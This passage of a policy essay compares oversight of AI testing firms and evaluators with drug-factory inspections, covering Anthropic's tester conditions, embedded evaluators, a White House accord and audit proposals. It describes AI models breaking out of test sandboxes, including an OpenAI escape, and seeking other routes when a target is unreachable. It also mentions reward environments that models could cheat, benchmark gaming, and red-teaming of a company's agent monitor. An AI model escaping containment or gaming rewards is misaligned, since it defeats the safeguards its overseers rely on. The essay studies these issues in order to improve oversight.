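After the break-ins during Irregular's tests, members of Congress had to ask for information by letter, which companies aren't obliged to answer. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic hadn't fully answered, such as which models and what period its first search had covered, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. An inspector could have gone to Anthropic or Irregular and asked to see the records.

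### What Anthropic asks of its testers

For now, clients set most of the conditions on testing firms. Anthropic published its conditions on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They apply to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

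By default, a hacking test must now run in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. Someone must verify this before every evaluation. The tester should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to escape, with people watching closely and ideally inside a second sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester will work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far.

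The tester must confirm that the exercise is solvable, because an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another way in. Every prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model that is told it has no internet access may conclude that anything it reaches is fake. A monitor that knows the limits must end the exercise and alert a person if the model crosses them.

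These conditions address nearly everything that went wrong at Irregular, including the open connection and the prompt that set no limits. But Anthropic doesn't name anyone, at the testing firm or on its own staff, who must do the verifying, and it doesn't mention any outside check that testers comply. It also "asked" its partners to commit to the practices without saying what happens to a partner that breaks them, though presumably Anthropic could withhold the model.

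The conditions also apply only to the testing firm. Anthropic doesn't mention the testers' subcontractors or the vendors that label its data. It is preparing similar practices for partners that use Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without the hacking safeguards.

OpenAI's August promise to review its arrangements with outside testers addresses many of the same issues, but it doesn't give testers a rule to follow. A firm that works for both companies could also have to meet two sets of conditions, whereas a drug contractor has one GMP standard for all its American customers.

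### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies have also begun to let outsiders examine the companies themselves. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators with expertise in frontier models who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

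METR set out its approach to this kind of work on 14 October, and the terms on secrecy are the most useful part to compare with drug inspections. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers can therefore tell when a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

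METR has criticised other companies' safeguards too. Its *Updates* records that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

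More money can fix the staffing problem, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Hiring people with fewer friends in the industry is harder but possible. The lack of authority is more serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its government supervisor. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic, shown by its published disagreements, is valuable, but it doesn't give METR a right to stay.

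OpenAI's version is narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September, though nothing obliged OpenAI to provide it. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are good choices but that the agreements fall short of that pledge.

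Even full access to a developer wouldn't give an evaluator access to the developer's contractors. An evaluator inside Anthropic could ask whether anyone had checked Irregular's network, but would need Irregular's cooperation to check it. The warning in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies here too, because an evaluator can read a developer's files for months and learn nothing about a vendor the developer never examined.

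### The White House accord

OpenAI says that its November agreements fulfil the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each developer agreed to monitor risks and set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the findings and the response. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord also covers protections against AI gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

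The board committee is a good idea because it can receive unwelcome findings that people below it would prefer to ignore. Emergent's executives had warnings for years. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves", which is a fair description as long as a company can break its commitments without penalty. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering making the framework binding.

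Making the accord binding wouldn't fix its vaguest part, the rules for assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, while another could commission a thorough examination, and both would have met the same commitment. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, and reports that clearly list what they leave out.

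Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it customers. Other firms in this debate also have a commercial interest. Apollo Research, which argues that outside testing means little without embedded evaluators, has been working to become an embedded evaluator and promotes its own monitoring product on the same website. Drug companies' consultants profit from GMP too, and a commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong. But it is a reason to let someone other than the assessors decide how much assessment a developer needs and who qualifies to do it.

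A legal duty to hire an assessor can also achieve little if lawmakers draft it badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require frontier developers to engage external evaluators and disclose results and incidents.

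### A clearinghouse for auditors

The most detailed answer to Desai's complaint would stop developers from choosing their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, supervise them, and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. Developers that opted in would pay fees into the system, which would also help new auditing firms get started.

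Neutral assignment and pooled fees resemble the reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. Accreditation would also create something close to a register of testing firms, and the clearinghouse could exclude bad firms if it had the power to withdraw their accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists prefers supervised private auditors to a new inspectorate partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

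The plan's weak point is that it is opt-in. Developers that expect a good report have reason to join, but one with something to hide can stay out and hire a more lenient firm. Customers or insurers might come to distrust developers that stay out, as investors would distrust a company without audited accounts, but audits are mandatory for public companies. The plan would also accredit only the firms that assess AI, so it would have to be extended to cover annotation vendors, whose workers write the training data.

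### No recipe to check against

A laboratory can measure whether a tablet contains the specified number of milligrams, but nobody can write a similar specification for a chatbot's honesty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and a model that scores well on an alignment benchmark may have learned to game it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure.

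When judging a finished model, this difference is one of kind, and no inspection scheme will remove it soon. It matters much less when judging a contractor, because rules for contractors can be exact. "No test machine can reach the internet" is as exact as a limit on milligrams, and an inspector can check it in a minute. An inspector can also check whether every rater who scores medical answers has passed a test on dangerous doses.

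Drug specifications can also miss problems, as when the contaminated heparin passed its standard test. GMP therefore covers how a factory works as well as what it makes. AI companies can specify their processes too, and Anthropic has started to. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. The environments now have to meet an agreed specification. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and any that needed repair had to pass a new review before Anthropic used them again. It also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. An outside inspector could look for wrongly dismissed warnings without having to know how honest the resulting model was.

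Some questions about the model can also be made more exact. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify in public. For example, evaluators can test the claim "our monitors cover every internal deployment", but "our model is aligned" is too vague to test.

### Eight days to test a model

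Outside testers get little time with a model before release. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 in August 2025 and two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and that SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If a developer released a model every six weeks and an inspector came every two years, about 17 models would appear between visits, and a certificate for a particular model would be out of date within weeks.

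Testing the final version can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

A drug inspector examines whether the plant has a system that catches bad batches between visits, rather than testing every batch. This approach suits fast-changing models better than periodic certificates do. A testing firm would check its network before every run, keep a dated record, and notify the agency of major changes, much as drug firms do under change control. The agency would arrive unannounced and compare the records with the machines. Commercial assurance is already speeding up. Desai describes a joint offering from an accountants' body and the certifier AIUC that retests AI agents every quarter.

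GMP changes too, but standards for AI contractors would have to change much faster, because a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. If an agency took 16 years to revise its rules, as European regulators will have done with their chapter on outsourced drug manufacturing, it would be inspecting AI contractors against outdated standards.

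### When everyone uses the same vendor

If an agency barred a firm like Irregular, safety tests at several leading developers might stop at once, and the developers might then release models with less testing. The agency would know this, so its threat to bar the firm wouldn't be very convincing.

FDA faced a more painful version of the same problem when it delayed Baxter's wider heparin recall to avoid a shortage. Regulators can also bar part of a firm's work. An agency might forbid a testing firm to run models without safeguards until it had rebuilt its network, but let it continue tests that don't require the rebuilt network.

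Inspection also costs less when developers share a vendor. One visit to Irregular in February could have protected four developers, and a published finding would have reached all of them on the same day. Concentration therefore makes prevention easier even though it makes punishment harder, and drug regulators already deal with both effects. Concentration is less of an issue in annotation, where the large companies have many more vendors to choose from.

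### Secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep outsiders away from unreleased models. FDA inspectors see drug companies' secrets, but the law forbids them to reveal what they see. A stolen drug recipe mainly hurts the company that owned it, whereas a stolen model without safeguards against its use for hacking could hurt many other people, so giving inspectors access to the models themselves carries a different kind of risk.

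Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported two security incidents at METR itself. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

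The best reply to concerns about secrecy is to give each outsider only the access that the job requires. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, consulted 39 experts and produced a matrix of the kinds of access and the risks each creates. An inspector checking Irregular's network would need its configuration and logs, but could do most of the work without access to a model. An inspector at an annotation vendor would need training records and a list of subcontractors. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse inspections of contractors, although it is a serious obstacle to public evaluation of frontier models.

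### Who can afford an inspection

Regulation has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose keeping records and preparing for inspections costs an annotation vendor €150,000 a year. A vendor with revenue of €150 million would spend 0.1% of it, while one with €1.5 million would spend 10%, which might be more than its profit. The small vendor could close, or it could become an unregistered subcontractor of the large one and do the same work where inspectors are less likely to see it. Desai warns that a process too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market, and the same would apply to vendors.

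Drug regulators have reduced this problem but haven't solved it. FDA charges contract manufacturers of generic drugs a lower yearly fee than companies that make their own generics, and it inspects risky plants more often than others. An AI regulator could do the same, so this too is a difference of degree. Registration could be free, and clients could pay for some of the record-keeping, since they are far richer than their vendors and already dictate most of the terms. A firm that labels photographs of cats might then only have to register and name its clients and subcontractors, while a firm whose raters judge medical answers would have to show an inspector what each rater had learned and when.
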